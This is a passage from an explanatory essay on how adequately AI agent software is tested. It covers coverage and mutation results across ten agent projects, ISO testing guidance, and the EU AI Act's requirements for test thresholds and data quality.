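| Kimi Code | 72 | 93 | 61 | 83 | 71 |
| Average | 49 | 44 | 37 | 41 | 34 |

The results are better evidence that most of the ten projects test all their code thinly than that they neglect the model-dependent code, which governs what an agent does. In eight projects, the tests ran a smaller share of the model-dependent lines than of all lines, which Xiong and colleagues take as a sign that developers give this code too little attention. But the tests covered a larger share of the model-dependent branches than of all branches in six projects, and in the other four the difference was less than two percentage points.

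The mutation scores show a second weakness. On average, the tests killed 34% of the mutants. For about 38%, they never ran the altered code, and for about 26%, they ran it but did not detect the change. They therefore missed more than four in ten of the mutants they ran. More tests of the same kind would help with the mutants that no test reached, but detecting the ones they ran but missed requires a better oracle.

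The researchers also examined a random sample of 700 decisions in the model-dependent code, such as whether a reply contains a tool call. The tests covered every outcome for only 26% of these decisions and no outcome for 50%. Decisions about tool calls were fully covered most often, at 38%, probably because each tool has a fixed format from which developers can work out what to test. Decisions about coordinating the agent's steps were fully covered least often, at 14%. Hasan and colleagues had found that workflows get a large share of developers' tests, so much of the workflow code may remain untested despite that effort.

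Kimi Code's tests use reusable stand-ins for the language model that produce realistic replies and sequences of tool calls, so a new test needs little preparation. OpenClaw's tests also use stand-ins, but developers have to assemble many of them separately for each situation.

Raising coverage also seems to reveal real faults here, which the experiments with neuron coverage mostly failed to show. Xiong and colleagues built a tool that writes tests for uncovered model-dependent code. Its tests detected 43 of 250 known past bugs in the projects, compared with 2 for the best general-purpose tool. It also found 122 bugs in the latest versions. Of these, 88 were previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 by the time the paper was submitted. However, the tests missed 207 of the 250 past bugs, so although raising coverage is a good way to find faults, high coverage is weak evidence that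 few remain.

Even complete coverage of a harness would provide little evidence about the language model. When a stand-in for the model always returns a sensible tool call, the tests show that the harness can carry out such a call, but not how often the real model makes one.

### What standards and laws require

ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, published in 2020, gives guidance on testing AI systems. It describes the oracle problem and suggests metamorphic testing, comparisons between systems and tests of combinations of conditions. It also describes several coverage measures for neural networks, including neuron coverage. Teams can use it to choose methods, but as an ISO technical report (TR), it sets no requirements.

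ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, a technical specification from 2025, applies the general international standards for software testing to AI systems. Under those standards, a team identifies the main risks, plans its tests around them and writes down in advance the criteria for ending testing. This makes it harder to stop just because the release date has arrived. But the team chooses these criteria itself, so two companies can follow the same process and set very different ones.

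The European Union's AI Act goes further by legally requiring providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to set thresholds before testing. Under Article 9, they must test each system before it goes on the market, using "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. They must also judge the remaining risk to be acceptable.

Article 9 does not specify the metric, the threshold or the level of confidence. Suppose a provider requires 90% accuracy and the system is right in 181 of 200 tests. Its observed accuracy is 90.5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 86% to 94%. The system passes if the threshold applies to the observed accuracy, and the result is inconclusive if the provider has to show that the true accuracy is at least 90%. "Probabilistic" could mean either, so a careful provider would specify which it means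 before testing.

Article 10 also requires test data to be representative enough for the system's purpose and as free of errors as possible. It sets no maximum share of wrong labels, although a few per cent can account for most of a good model's apparent mistakes. Article 15 requires providers to state the system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use, so buyers can see what the provider regarded as enough and judge whether they agree.

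The Act as passed in 2024 set a starting date of August 2026 for most high-risk systems, and August 2027 for those in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, partly because the technical standards meant to spell out the requirements weren't ready.

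### Do they mean the same thing by an adequate test?

Researchers, standards writers and developers agree that testing should find faults before users do, but they judge adequacy differently. Researchers usually measure a property of the tests, such as the share of code they run or the share of mutants they kill. Standards writers ask whether a team chose suitable criteria in advance and met them. Developers' unit tests mostly show whether the software still works after a change, and few projects have a rule for deciding when they have enough tests.

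A project can therefore meet one group's standard but not another's. Suppose a company builds an agent that screens job applications, and its unit tests run 93% of the harness with a stand-in for the language model. These tests are unusually thorough by the researchers' measure, but they give the company no evidence for Article 9 because the real model hasn't judged any applications. Testing in the Act's sense is closer to what Hasan and colleagues call evaluation.

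If the company then ran the real agent on 2,000 past applications and met an accuracy threshold it had set beforehand, it would have much better evidence of how the agent treats applicants. But if the database never failed during those runs, the company would still need the unit tests to learn whether the agent rejects everyone whose file it can't open.

In both cases, the result also depends on an oracle whose quality nobody has to measure. If recruiters wrongly rejected many past applicants, an agent that repeats their mistakes will meet the threshold more easily than one that corrects them. Article 10's requirement about errors in the data comes closest to addressing this, but a provider could follow every step described here without reporting how often its oracle is wrong. Requiring providers to report that error rate with their test results would be a small addition and would make many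 claims of adequate testing easier to check.
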